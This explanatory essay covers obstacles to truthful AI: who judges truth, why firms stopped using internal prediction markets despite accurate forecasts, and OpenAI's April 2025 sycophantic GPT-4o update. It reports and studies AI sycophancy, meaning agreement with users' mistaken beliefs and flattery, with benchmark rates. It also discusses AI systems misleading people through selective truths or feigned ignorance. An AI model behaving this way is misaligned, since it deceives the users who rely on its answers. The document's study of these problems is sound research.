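# Obstacles to truthful AI: who resists it, and who decides what is true

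## What a truthful AI is, and what it is measured against

A truthful AI system avoids stating falsehoods. This became more important in practice with language models, which learn from very large amounts of text to produce their own and now power chatbots such as ChatGPT. In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) describe these models as rivals to search engines for questions that require some synthesis, and cite an estimate that AI writes at least part of about 9% of US news articles.

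Much of the research on truthful AI is about how to build a system that makes fewer mistakes. But true answers are useful only if people want them and can agree on what counts as true. A train timetable usually meets both conditions, but an answer about the minimum wage may meet neither.

### How a language model arrives at an answer

Developers begin by training a model to predict text. The model receives the opening words of a document, such as a web page, a book or a forum argument, and predicts the next word. The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters, the many numbers inside it, to improve these predictions. After enough training, the parameters hold a great deal of information about the world, which users can draw out by asking questions.

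That objective doesn't single out truth. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) gives examples from GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, GPT-3 answered that you will have seven years of bad luck. It placed the closest supermarket on the corner of Main Street and Elm Street, which is plausible for an American web page but was false for the authors, who were in Oxford. Evans and colleagues argued that a bigger model would make fewer arithmetic mistakes, because those came from poor prediction. But with the same training it would still give the mirror answer, which was a good prediction of what people write. They called this argument speculative, and it applies only to text prediction, which is now just the first stage of training a model.

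The next stage is preference training, in which human or automated raters score the model's answers and further training shifts the model toward the kind of answer that scored well. Raters can notice that an answer is witty or agreeable much faster than they can check its claims, so careless scoring can teach a model sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. This can happen without anyone intending it. Evans and colleagues imagine an owner who trains a system to win clicks and never thinks about deception. The system can barely, if at all, distinguish true from false, but it still produces misleading headlines because they scored well. The same procedure pushes a model toward truth when raters check claims carefully.

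Two more inputs can affect the answer when someone asks a question. Many systems retrieve documents and compose an answer from them, so its accuracy depends largely on whoever assembles the sources. The developer or operator also usually supplies a system prompt, standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message. People therefore choose the training text, the scoring, the sources and the instructions, and any of those choices can improve or distort the answer.

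### Truthful, honest, factual

It is tempting to ask simply that an AI system not lie. Evans and colleagues, most of them then at the University of Oxford, thought this the wrong target, and their reasons turn on three definitions. For every statement S:

- a system is truthful if, whenever it states S, S is true;
- a system is honest if, whenever it states S, it believes S;
- a system is undeluded if, whenever it believes S, S is true.

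An honest system is truthful if it is also undeluded, but otherwise it may sincerely tell you things that are wrong.

Enforcing an honesty rule would require a way to read a system's beliefs, and it is unclear what beliefs, if any, a language model has. A developer could evade the rule by building a system whose insides nobody can interpret. Worse, if stating a falsehood is advantageous, an honesty rule rewards the system for coming to believe it. A truthfulness rule avoids these problems because judges can compare a system's statements with the world without knowing its beliefs. But a system that never states anything counts as truthful, and as honest too. Systems must be allowed to abstain, meaning decline to answer or say they don't know, but not on every question.

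Perfect truthfulness isn't achievable, and judges don't know everything either. Evans and colleagues therefore proposed a standard against "negligent falsehoods", meaning statements that are unacceptably likely to be false, where an AI system of the time could feasibly have recognised this. In one of their examples, an AI system that sells hats tells customers that a hat blocks almost all ultraviolet light, when it blocks only the UVB part. Judges would establish the facts about the hat, then put the same question to comparable systems. The statement would be negligent if nearly all of those systems gave a more accurate answer or said they didn't know.

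Neither motive nor harm matters under this test, whereas human law often requires intent to deceive, damage, or both. Certifiers would examine systems before release, adjudicators would rule on statements challenged afterwards, and the standard would become stricter as AI improved. This scheme, like any legal duty of truth for AI, would need someone with the authority to rule on what is true.

Whoever checks a model's statements needs something to check them against. Researchers call this a reference standard, or ground truth, and it can be an answer key, expert labels, an official source or a later outcome. Factuality is how far a model's statements agree with the chosen standard, and benchmarks (standardised tests for AI models) measure factuality rather than truth. The difference matters mainly when the standard is mistaken, because a model then loses marks for correct answers that contradict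 it.

### Questions, standards and judges

Every test of truthfulness needs a question, a reference standard and a judge who decides whether the answer matches the standard. How much trouble these requirements cause depends mostly on the question.

Suppose someone asks when the last train leaves. Anyone can check the answer against the timetable or on the platform, so it makes little difference who judges it.

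Whether a crack in the living-room wall is dangerous is harder. Most people would call a surveyor, and the surveyor's trained opinion then serves as the standard. A second surveyor may disagree with the first. For this reason researchers report inter-rater agreement, which is how often independent judges give the same item the same label, often with a correction for chance. If agreement is low, no model can match all the experts at once, and its score depends on whose labels the testers picked. (The wall may settle the matter, some years later.)

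Whether the government should raise the minimum wage is partly a factual question, because the answer depends on what would happen to employment. Evans and colleagues use the employment question as an example on which people confidently hold contradictory answers without any obvious error on either side. The rest is about values. Someone has to weigh higher pay for many workers against lost jobs for some, and findings about employment can't settle how to weigh them. An answer key that lists only "yes" includes that value judgment without stating it.

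Whether minimum wage laws reduce employment is a contested question, meaning that informed people or institutions disagree about the answer or about what evidence would settle it. For such questions, Evans and colleagues suggested that judges leave the answer open and penalise overconfidence. A system could then say that minimum wage laws do not seem to reduce employment much in most places, provided it added that many people read the evidence differently. It could even say that the Earth seems flat to it, provided it mentioned that almost every scientist disagrees. The rule is deliberately lenient because the judges may be wrong, and a mistaken consensus should be open to challenge. The system could also report what surveys of economists have found, which is easy to check.

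### Who would rather not know

The first obstacle to truthful AI is that true answers harm the interests of some people and organisations. Evans and colleagues mention a man who has been committing fraud, a ruling party with a scandal to hide, and a 1950s claim that smoking causes cancer. They expected people with such interests to object on general grounds, such as free speech or the cost of compliance, and perhaps to believe their own arguments. In *AI for Epistemics: The Good, the Bad and the Ugly*, the research organisation Forethought likewise argues that people can distort what others believe without a grand scheme, because motivated reasoning can produce much of the distortion.

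Opponents can also attack whoever judges what is true. Evans and colleagues recall that Fox News lost trust among Donald Trump's supporters when it called the 2020 US election for Joe Biden. Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) anticipates the same trouble for tools that would rate public figures on their past accuracy, because unreliable sources have a strong incentive to call the ratings unreliable and might set up rival ones. Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024) argues that people may welcome a new method for finding the truth while they expect it to support them, and oppose it once they learn that it won't.

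Evans and colleagues doubted that customer demand would be enough to make AI systems truthful. Buyers cannot pay to avoid falsehoods they fail to notice, and some of the benefit of a truthful system, such as greater trust in general, goes to people who never bought it. Evans and colleagues compared this to corruption, which persists in many countries although customers would presumably rather deal with clean firms.

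The second obstacle is disagreement about the standard, which can arise even when nobody has anything to hide, as with the two surveyors. The two obstacles often occur together, as in the minimum wage debate, where the interests are powerful and the evidence is ambiguous. In the dispute over evolution and intelligent design, the interests are strong but the evidence is clear. The difference matters because better evidence can end a sincere disagreement but may do very little about a party that wants to hide the answer.

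### Early objections to truthfulness standards

Critics soon pointed out that a judging body can directly observe only whether a statement passes its own procedure, not whether the statement is true. Developers who want their systems to pass will train them to satisfy that procedure. One critic preferred to call systems that pass "credible", arguing that "truthful" invites more trust than the procedure justifies.

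The same critic worried that a rule against explicit falsehoods leaves other ways to mislead people. A system that gains from misleading them can use a slanted selection of truths, a story, or a show of ignorance. If a system that plainly knows a subject says it has no idea whether a claim is true and only reports the consensus, listeners will start to suspect the consensus. Evans and colleagues had held, by contrast, that expressing less confidence always makes a statement less likely to count as negligent. The critic compared such a system to a chess program that may not give checkmate with its queen but will still beat a weak opponent another way. If certification raises people's trust, they will be more trusting of the kinds of persuasion the rule still allows.

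*Truthful AI* offers a partial answer called truthfulness amplification. A suspicious user can ask follow-up questions, such as whether an independent auditor would judge the last three minutes of conversation misleading, and the system must then answer truthfully or refuse in a way that looks bad. The critic replied that this protects people who think to ask, and that a system with a detailed picture of its user could predict when they won't. This objection looks strong against a highly persuasive system, but it has much less force against one that gives people information about trains.

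Other objections concerned who would control the judges. Evans and colleagues had themselves warned that someone could appoint politically sympathetic judges, that the early rulings would become precedent, and that AI judges approved under those rulings would go on to apply them. They suggested having several judging bodies, or decentralised ones modelled on Wikipedia or prediction markets (markets where people bet on future events), and basing rulings on evidence instead of precedent. Commenters were not reassured. One wrote that people also complain of political bias at Wikipedia and in universities, and that prediction markets work on questions whose answers become known fairly soon. For other questions, nobody seems to know much about how to prevent political capture of the judges.

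In reply, the authors' side conceded that the boundary was worth drawing and that the original passage may have sounded too hopeful. They also argued that capture comes in degrees, that most of what people ask an AI has little to do with politics, and that standards could be voluntary, with users choosing among competing evaluators. A commenter answered that each major ideology would then get its own certified AI. Most questions probably do have little to do with politics, but interested parties concentrate their efforts on the questions they care about. A judging body could therefore be accurate on nearly every question and still be captured on one that matters to somebody powerful.

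In *AMA on Truthful AI* (Cotton-Barratt and Evans, 2021), a public question session held in October 2021, a questioner raised a related worry that politicians and chief executives who took up the idea might increase the pressure on AI systems to say false things. Those answering agreed that the danger was real. They argued that some regulation would probably come anyway once AI had deceived people repeatedly, and that it would be better if the people drafting it had thought about the trade-offs. They also argued that the burden of proof falls on anyone who would leave a problem alone for fear that fixing it breeds complacency. The questioner came to endorse the project, but doubted that the regulation it inspired would differ much from the default. Forethought later wrote that laws against blatant AI falsehoods could be good with reasonable judges and a high threshold, but very bad as a tool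 for pushing political agendas.

### What better technology leaves over

By 2026 the technical side of the problem looked easier to solve than it had in 2021. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics*, from early that year, concerns AI tools that help people work out what is true. Two years earlier, the main constraint on such tools had been the quality of the underlying models. Now many useful ones could probably run on existing models, but nobody had built them. As AI takes over more research and development, Forethought expects other bottlenecks to matter more: computing power, adoption and trust, and "ground truth evaluation" (some signal of what a good answer is). Money can buy computing power, but it is much less clear that it can buy willing users or an agreed standard.

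Forethought's *Design Sketches* estimates that it might cost between one and ten US cents for an AI system to consider a social media post and draft a note of context, which is trivial for a post that thousands of people will read. It is uncertain whether people would adopt such notes across the web, and whether they would trust the good versions and distrust the distorted ones. Owen Cotton-Barratt, joint first author of *Truthful AI*, helped to announce these sketches. In *Some tools for collective epistemics*, Cotton-Barratt, Lizka and Sourbut (2026) hope that making it easier to track who is trustworthy could lead to an equilibrium that rewards honesty.

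Forethought sees two main ways for this to go wrong. In "trust lock-in", a tool gains early trust that it doesn't deserve and then proves hard to displace, perhaps because it recommends itself. In "epistemic misalignment", the ground truth is so poor that a powerful tool steers people's thinking away from the truth without their noticing. Forecasting should suffer least, because events eventually show which forecasts were right, and a good record ought to attract users. For tools that track misinformation, the main worry is misplaced trust. Conceptual research is the hardest case, since people are bad at telling whether an idea clarifies something or is merely satisfying. A reader who commented on *AI for Epistemics: The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* said that AI was making leaps in mathematics and coding, where feedback is fast and easy to get, but still could not give a trustworthy verdict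 on a paper from an unfamiliar field.

In a live dispute, the two obstacles are hard to tell apart, because a party that dislikes an answer will usually say that the standard is wrong, and sometimes the party is right. Three questions help to separate them: who gains or loses from a true answer, what people check the answer against, and who chose that standard.

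## Company prediction markets: accurate forecasts that firms stopped using

Forecasting looks like a favourable case for truthful answers, because the outcome settles who was right. Internal prediction markets, in which a firm's employees bet on its sales, deadlines and other business questions, had good forecasting records. More than a hundred companies had run one by 2009, the economist Koleman Strumpf reported in his introduction to *Corporate Applications of Prediction Markets* (2009), a special journal issue. Yet most firms used them only for a short time, according to *Prediction Markets in The Corporate Setting* (Yagudin, Sempere and Lifland, 2021), a report for the lending company Upstart. Disagreement about what was true can't explain why these firms stopped using them.

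### How bets become a probability

The organiser of a prediction market issues a contract that pays $1 if a stated event happens, such as a product shipping by 30 June, and nothing if it doesn't. If the probability of the event is p, the contract is worth p dollars on average. A price of 54 cents therefore implies a probability of 54%, provided the traders are reasonably well informed.

An engineer who knows about a serious bug and puts the chance at 40% can sell the contract at 54 cents and expect to gain 14 cents. Selling pushes the price down, so the price reflects some of what the engineer knows even though the engineer hasn't told anybody about the bug. If trading is anonymous, the boss can't punish the engineer for selling.

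A company market may have so few traders that the engineer finds no buyer. Most firms avoid this problem by using an automated market maker, a program that accepts every trade and then adjusts the price. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, devised the usual formula. For a yes-or-no question that opens at 50%, the price is 1/(1 + e^(−n/b)), where n is the number of "yes" contracts traders have bought minus the number they have sold, and b is a number the organiser picks. With b = 100, net purchases of 20 contracts raise the price to about 55%. A larger b makes each bet move the price less but increases the amount the organiser can lose. Traders usually bet with artificial money, and the best traders win small prizes.

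### Accuracy at Google, Ford and Koch

Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2013), in *Corporate Prediction Markets*, studied the markets at Google, Ford and Koch Industries, which makes chemicals, fuels and other basic materials. (Bo Cowgill had helped to create Google's market while working there.)

| | Google | Ford | Koch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | April 2005 to September 2007 | May to December 2010 | March 2008 to January 2013 |
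| Who could trade | All employees | Staff in relevant departments | Hand-picked staff |
| Traders | 1,465 | 902 | 57 |
| Questions | 270 | 149 | 1,345 |
| Main topics | Company goals, outside news | Weekly car sales, appeal of new features | Commodity prices, the economy, politics |
| Rewards | Raffle, $10,000 a quarter | Raffle for $100 gift certificates | Publicity for top traders |
| Market's error against the experts' | 27% lower | 26% lower | 8–9% lower |

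The error here is mean squared error, the average of the squared gaps between forecast and outcome, so large misses count heavily. Ford is the hardest test because its experts produced the official sales forecasts that the company used to plan production. It is also the smallest, with 78 forecasts covering six models over 13 weeks. If Ford's market and experts had been equally good, a difference in error this large would still have appeared about one time in ten. The statistical evidence is much stronger at Google and Koch, but the tests were easier. Experts there had only helped to set up the questions, for instance by dividing the possible number of Gmail users into five equally likely ranges, and may not have tried as hard.

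The clearest bias was optimism. At Google, contracts on projects finishing on time were overpriced by about 24 percentage points, other things equal, while those on demand for its products showed no clear optimism. Members of a project's team and their friends tended to bet on good outcomes, as did new recruits. Some of them may have been trying to impress management, but prices for good outcomes also rose briefly by 3 or 4 points after a 2% rise in Google's shares, which looks more like mood than strategy. More experienced and successful traders bet against the biases, which had disappeared by the end of the period.

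Ford's market in new features did worse. It overrated ideas that employees were lukewarm about, though the data cover only its first 15 days. Koch's markets showed almost no bias, perhaps because they concerned events outside the company. On the whole, the markets gave managers somewhat better forecasts than they already had, and Ford acted on some of them. It said in 2011 that it had decided, because of the trading, to leave a bike carrier and an in-car vacuum cleaner out of future models.

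### What Google's managers did with the forecasts

Google's market in that study was called Prophit. About a fifth of employees bet on it over three years, according to *The Death and Life of Prediction Markets at Google* (2024) by Dan Schwarz, a former Google engineer who built Prophit's successor.

Prophit's best-known success concerned a senior hire. For six quarters in a row, Google had set a goal of filling the post and failed, and bettors gave it poor odds. An executive joked at a company meeting that he was "shocked and outraged by the lack of brown-nosing". Managers then changed the plans for the team, decided what kind of candidate they wanted, and filled the post that quarter. This is only one case. Cowgill and Zitzewitz had hoped to test whether markets made success more likely by randomly choosing which goals got one, but Google had too few goals for the test to detect an effect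 of any plausible size.

Prophit ended because Google couldn't launch it publicly, not because managers were hostile to it. Google had meant it to become a public product, but online betting was mostly illegal in the United States. Google, Yahoo and Microsoft jointly asked the federal commodities regulator to permit prediction markets, but after the 2008 financial crisis there was no longer support for loosening financial rules. Without a public launch in prospect, the team couldn't get engineers, and the last markets paid out in 2011. Cowgill wrote the next year that the team should have treated the internal version as a product in its own right.

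Schwarz tried that idea at Waymo, the self-driving car company that grew out of Google. He ran a market on safety measures and showed the forecasts to every senior manager who would meet him, but no manager backed the project. One vice-president said the forecasts would help communicate these measures across the company's divisions, then said this conflicted with his own division's aim of restricting such information.

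In April 2020 Schwarz launched a second market at Google, Gleangen. By late 2022 some 15,000 employees had bet on it, and several times it had shown a high probability that Google would adopt a pandemic policy long before management did so. Persuading managers to use it was harder. Google's supply-chain teams forecast how many computers and how much power and land its data centres would need, and an overestimate could waste hundreds of millions of dollars. Most of the managers accepted that Gleangen would make the forecasts more accurate, but their superiors rewarded them for other things, such as a process that was transparent and easy to adjust. The existing process also determined which parts of Google got scarce resources, and a new forecast might have disrupted that allocation.

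Gleangen then missed a large opportunity simply because its questions were poorly chosen. In 2022 it ran a contest on language models, and six months in, OpenAI released ChatGPT and Google's leaders rushed to respond. Executives would have wanted to know when Microsoft would put language models into Outlook, but contestants had been forecasting when Google would put them into Gmail.

Some firms have continued with internal prediction markets. Google's Gleangen got paid staff, and Schwarz still called it the company's current internal market in 2026. The AI company Anthropic announced an internal market for its decision-makers in 2024, and TechSpot's *Meta employees are now testing Zuckerberg's prediction-market app* (2026) describes a play-money trial among Meta's staff.

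### When a manager does better if nobody knows

Suppose a firm is about to launch a product. Success would gain it 10 million and failure would lose it 5 million. An internal market puts the chance of success at 20%. The expected value of the launch is

0.2 × 10 million − 0.8 × 5 million = −2 million,

so the firm should cancel. Launching pays only if 10p − 5(1 − p) is above zero, which requires p to be above one third. (The contract must be about success if the firm launches, with bets refunded if it doesn't. Otherwise the price would also reflect the chance of cancellation.)

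Without the market, the directors rely on the project manager, who tells them the chances are about even. At 50%, the launch has an expected value of 2.5 million, so they go ahead. Knowing the true probability would save the firm 2 million on average.

The manager's incentives differ from the firm's. If the firm cancels, the manager loses the post at once. If it launches, the manager keeps the post for now, with a one-in-five chance of keeping it afterwards, and the 5 million is somebody else's money. The manager would therefore prefer to launch whether the chance of success was 20% or 2%. The manager may sincerely believe that the chances are even, and can oppose a prediction market without lying, just by saying that a betting game would distract the team. Individuals also avoid unwelcome news, but here the shareholders pay for it.

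Hanson described such motives in *Who Cares About Forecast Accuracy?* (Cato Unbound, 2011). After a project fails, people often look for scapegoats, so managers don't want a record showing that respected colleagues had doubts. The firms he tried to sell markets to mostly believed that the markets were cheap and accurate, but still weren't interested. He also gave a less discreditable reason, which is that people work hardest when they think a deadline is neither hopeless nor safe, and an accurate forecast can spoil that impression. In the example, though, hiding the figure would help the firm only if the extra effort raised the chance of success from 20% to more than one third.

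Cowgill and Zitzewitz knew of four companies where senior management shut down or limited a market after it forecast trouble with a project. One of those projects, which they couldn't name, became a well-known debacle. They suggested that top managers may prefer a vaguer measure of their own performance, or may already have known about the trouble and not wanted the whole staff to hear of it. Both explanations are guesses about anonymous cases, and four is a small share of the hundred or more companies that had tried markets. But the ordinary cost of running a market doesn't easily explain why managers acted after these forecasts.

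### Legal reasons for not wanting to know

An accurate forecast can also create legal obligations. Cowgill and Zitzewitz point out that if a market shows an important project is about to fail, everyone who has seen the price may hold inside information. A company with publicly traded shares must then restrict employees' trading in its shares or tell investors early. For this reason, Google ran no markets on the goals that mattered most to its share price, such as revenue from advertising auctions. Hanson (2007) likewise reported in *Insider Trading and Prediction Markets* that managers cited insider-trading rules when they kept markets away from the most valuable topics.

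In *Corporate Applications of Prediction Markets*, the law professor Tom Bell thought that firms could manage the risk by running separate markets for executives and other staff, warning traders not to use what they learn, and mixing in decoy questions with false prices. He also noted that no company would welcome the burden of producing evidence for an investigation into trading in its shares.

The risk of lawsuits gives firms another reason to avoid prediction markets. In US litigation, each side can generally demand the other's relevant internal records. Suppose the firm in the example launches, the product fails, and investors sue. A dated price of 20% would help the investors argue that the managers knew of the danger and should have acted on it or disclosed it. Without the market, the managers could more easily say that the failure surprised them. A price of 80% would help the defence,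 but managers must decide whether to open a market before they know the price. It is hard to say how often this deters firms, since few would announce it.

By 2026 lawyers were giving similar warnings about public markets such as Kalshi and Polymarket, where anyone may bet real money. In *How to Stay Ahead of the Risk That Your Insiders Could Trade*, Bandy, Fox and colleagues (2026) worry that an employee's bet could reveal a product's launch date, or that employees might manipulate events to win. King & Spalding's *A New Wave of Prediction Market Risk Is About to Break* expects disputes over disclosure where managers allegedly knew that outsiders were betting on false information about the company. Here too it matters what managers can be shown to have known, although no internal forecast is involved.

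### Politics or poor value?

Hanson attributes the decline of company markets to office politics. He argues that managers withhold information because it gives them an advantage over their colleagues, and a market spreads that information. In his 2007 paper he observed that front-line employees and top managers were keener on markets than middle managers were, as his explanation predicts. Strumpf likewise expected threatened managers to lobby hard against the markets.

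*How employees who bet can guide a company's future* (Taylor, 2010), an article about the market vendor Crowdcast, gives two supporting anecdotes. At a large video-game company, employees' bets on review scores were 32% more accurate than the marketing department's predictions, and more senior employees were less accurate. At a consumer goods firm, a trial market beat the official forecast on every measure, but the head of sales, who had been there for 20 years, ignored the result, and Crowdcast didn't get the contract. Crowdcast supplied both stories and had an interest in blaming the customer.

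The rival explanation is that most markets weren't worth running. Yagudin and colleagues start from the value of information, the principle that a forecast is worth something only if it changes a decision. In the launch example, a market that moved the estimate from 60% to 50% would be worth nothing, however accurate, because the firm would launch either way. Even a market that might reveal the 20% has to justify its cost. If one market in forty prevents a launch that would lose 2 million on average, the expected saving is 50,000 per market. Yagudin and colleagues estimate that the time Google's staff spent betting cost roughly $1.5 million, with a range of $50,000 to $15 million.

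Michael Story, who worked on the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting study, nearly always advises leaders against setting up a market, though they often come to him eager to do so. He writes in *Why I generally don't recommend internal prediction markets or forecasting tournaments* that a serious effort costs at least six figures and that few employees enjoy forecasting. Bettors also want precise questions, such as whether North Korea will test a missile that flies more than 900 miles by a given date, whereas leaders want to know how worried to be about North Korea. And a market can't reveal a danger that nobody has thought to ask about. Story says forecasters are being self-serving when they emphasize bureaucratic politics. He does recommend markets where people have strong incentives to lie, which is fairly close to the situation Hanson describes.

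Nearly everyone in this argument has something to sell. Hanson was pitching markets to firms, Story was promoting a forecasting centre that offers an alternative, and Yagudin and colleagues listed their own forecasting group among the alternatives. The latter were at least candid about their uncertainty: they were much surer that markets fail to catch on than of any reason why. Nuño Sempere argued that if markets were worth it, firms such as Google would already be using them. Misha Yagudin replied that plenty of good management techniques go unused. (Google had in fact launched Gleangen the year before.)

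Neither explanation fully fits Google's history. Prophit lost its staff when the plan for a public product collapsed, and the contest on language models used the wrong questions. The Waymo vice-president was protecting control over information, as Hanson would expect. The supply-chain managers are an intermediate case, because they had nothing to hide but would have gained little from better accuracy.

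Cost and weak questions probably explain why most of the markets that gradually fell out of use did so, and politics probably explains why management closed a few others after bad news. But these explanations overlap. If managers and lawyers keep markets away from the most important topics, the forecasts will change few decisions. An outside consultant would then correctly conclude that the market costs too much for what it delivers, without seeing that managers and lawyers had restricted the questions.

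### From markets to AI forecasts

Sempere's main evidence against the political explanation was that firms readily buy machine-learning forecasts of things like sales and supply needs. If managers disliked accuracy itself, they should have resisted those too. A defender of Hanson can answer that such forecasts usually reach a few specialists instead of the whole staff, and that executives aren't blamed for failing to predict things like the weather. This answer is less convincing for software that forecasts staff turnover or project timelines, which managers are supposed to foresee.

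Language models could remove much of the cost. An early comparison, published in 2024 by the Gleangen team and a Google DeepMind researcher, found that Google's PaLM 2, a model now several generations old, forecast much better than chance but worse than the human crowd. In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute projected that AI would overtake the best human forecasters in late 2026, with a range from December 2025 to January 2028. Schwarz, who now runs a company that sells AI forecasts, reports this in Asterisk's *Are Prediction Markets Good for Anything?* (2026). He adds that a chatbot can answer the vague questions that markets handle badly and discuss what to do about the answer.

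Organisations may not act on better forecasts. Schwarz reviewed the markets on Kalshi and Polymarket from January 2024 to March 2026 and found 6,797 that might be useful. He saw accurate prices in the markets on policy, leaders' promises and the meaning of news, but little sign that anyone was using them. The forecasting site Metaculus, his former employer, has published well-calibrated forecasts for over ten years "with minimal institutional impact". He could identify no hospital system or government body that used Kalshi's weekly markets on Covid cases, although these were thinly traded and sometimes badly wrong. Markets that tracked risks such as war were the exception, because energy traders and shipping companies had a use for the odds and the press reported them.

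This evidence is limited because Schwarz decided for himself which markets counted as useful, and firms may have acted on prices without saying so publicly. The forecasts also came mostly from human bettors, so the evidence shows how much organisations want forecasts in general, and only indirectly what they will do with forecasts made by AI. Asterisk's article cites an OpenAI finding that about 81% of work-related messages to its chatbot fall into two categories: handling information, and making decisions, giving advice or solving problems. Much of that advice presumably contains implicit forecasts, but the finding doesn't show whether any firm has cancelled a project because of the chatbot's reply.

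Company markets are therefore only a partial analogy for AI inside firms. The manager in the example loses the post whether the 20% comes from a market or a language model, so the motive to avoid the figure is the same. The legal worry probably applies too, since a stored conversation is also a dated record, but the concern about cost mostly doesn't. A market also draws on what employees know and haven't said, while a model relies only on its training and whatever documents the firm gives it. If the engineer has told nobody about the bug, the model's figure may not reflect it. Managers may then have a sound reason to distrust that figure, which would be harder to claim about a market with a good record.

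Company markets and chatbots also differ in who sees their forecasts. Google put Prophit's prices on the home page of its internal website, where even new employees could see them. A chatbot's estimate can stay with the person who asked for it, which makes it less threatening to managers and much easier to ignore. An AI system would be more like the markets if all staff could see its running estimate of whether the firm's most important project will succeed.

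## GPT-4o's flattering update and what users reward

In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of its chatbot ChatGPT that flattered users. The company partly blamed how users had been rating the chatbot's answers, even though users often have reason to reward true ones. Unlike a manager who has something to gain by ignoring an accurate forecast, someone who asks a chatbot whether a business plan is sound usually wants to know, and loses money if the answer is wrong.

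### The update of April 2025

OpenAI rolled out a new version of GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, on Thursday 24 and Friday 25 April 2025. The new version praised users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). By Sunday, staff could see that something was wrong. They changed the system prompt that night to limit the damage, and on Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

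The update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, fresher data and memory (what ChatGPT retains about a user from earlier conversations). In preference training, OpenAI scores a model's answers with several reward signals, for qualities such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. This was an early assessment, and the company published no experiment separating the effect of the thumbs data from that of the other changes.

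OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, posted on 29 April, had given the simpler explanation that the company had put too much weight on short-term feedback. It mentioned thumbs-up data as if using it were routine. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, understood from the longer post that OpenAI had never before added a reward of this kind. He considered it risky to include thumbs-up data at all.

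OpenAI tested the update before releasing it, and the standard evaluations generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, giving the new model to a small number of users to compare their reactions with everyone else's, and those users seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style than about sycophancy. None of the tests that a model had to pass before release measured sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for a while and OpenAI's published rules for its models discourage it. OpenAI released the update because of the good test results, despite the testers' doubts. It later called this "the wrong call", and promised to test for sycophancy and to let doubts of this kind block a release.

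The A/B test could hardly have caught the problem because it judged the model by users' approval, which the new reward signal also measured. If training had made the model better at winning approval through flattery, the test would have recorded an improvement.

### From a thumbs-up to a habit

Researchers had described this risk well before the update. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found sycophancy in five AI assistants and looked for a cause in the human ratings that developers use to train them. They analysed roughly 15,000 pairs of answers. Matching the user's beliefs raised an answer's chance of being preferred by about 6%, according to the summary in *PARROT* (2025), a later sycophancy benchmark.

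That sounds too small to matter, but training can turn a slight preference into a strong habit. Suppose a user states a mistaken belief, and an untrained model is equally likely to correct it or to agree. Raters compare the two answers and choose the agreeable one 56 times in 100. Developers commonly fit a reward model to such choices, meaning a second model that predicts what raters will prefer, on the assumption that

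P(raters prefer the agreeable answer) = 1/(1 + e^(−d)),

where d is the agreeable answer's reward minus the correction's. For 56%, d is about 0.24. Further training, if it runs to completion, multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(reward/β) and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The developer picks β, and a small β lets the model move a long way from where it started. With β = 0.1, the odds of agreeing go from even to e^2.4, or about 11 to 1. The model now agrees with the mistaken user about 92% of the time, although the raters were nearly indifferent.

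Other reward signals can prevent this. Suppose the main signal favours the correction by 0.3. Used alone, it would cut the agreeable answer to about 5%. If the developer then gives half the weight to that signal and half to the raters' signal, the correction's advantage shrinks to about 0.03, and the model agrees about 43% of the time. Nobody has decided that the model should agree more. (These weights are invented, since OpenAI hasn't published its own.)

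Two studies from late 2026 suggest that user approval is only one source of sycophancy, and perhaps not the main one. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) examined three small open models whose developers had released a copy from each stage of training. Between text prediction and preference training, developers normally train a model on example requests with good responses. After that middle stage, the models' scores on three sycophancy benchmarks were already at least 92% of their scores after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. Yang and colleagues conclude that the developers who choose the examples may be more responsible for sycophancy than users who like agreement. This doesn't contradict OpenAI's account, because GPT-4o had been through all these stages before April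 2025, and a new reward signal can make a sycophantic model more sycophantic.

The other study, by researchers at Meta, is *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026). Agreeing with someone who is right isn't sycophancy, so the researchers had an AI grader judge the user's claim as well as the reply. In three collections of human ratings, raters more often preferred the more agreeable answer, by modest margins of 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. The preference was often strongest when the user deserved agreement, but on Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote between two models' answers, the margin was 23.4 points when the user had made a moral or personal claim that the grader considered invalid. In a collection designed to study people's differing values, raters slightly preferred the less agreeable answer to the same kind of claim.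 The results seem to depend a good deal on who the raters are and what they think their job is.

Automated raters can have the same bias even when no human involved likes flattery. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a language model to write grading criteria for attractive qualities such as supportiveness. Its criteria for "social harmony" rewarded responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". A small model trained on 20 such sets of criteria agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% when the criteria rewarded the opposite qualities. The difference is small, even though the researchers had picked qualities likely to produce one.

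### How newer models score

Sycophancy benchmarks measure different behaviour, so no single score settles how sycophantic current models are. Bhattacharjee and colleagues wrote 3,298 messages designed to provoke unwarranted agreement and sent them to 14 models, the newest from early 2026. The models agreed inappropriately at rates from 0.18% to 47.88%. Some of Anthropic's Claude models were close to zero, while Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was at about 24%. Heavy sycophancy is therefore avoidable, and developers can evidently get it very low on a test like this one.

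They then placed a one-paragraph profile of the user before the message, much as a chatbot with a memory might. Inappropriate agreement rose in all 14 models, by 7 percentage points on average. The increase was 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else had almost no effect. The users were synthetic and the messages were meant to be difficult, so these figures don't show how often inappropriate agreement happens in ordinary use. But they raise doubts about one of the remedies OpenAI announced in April 2025, offering more personalisation.

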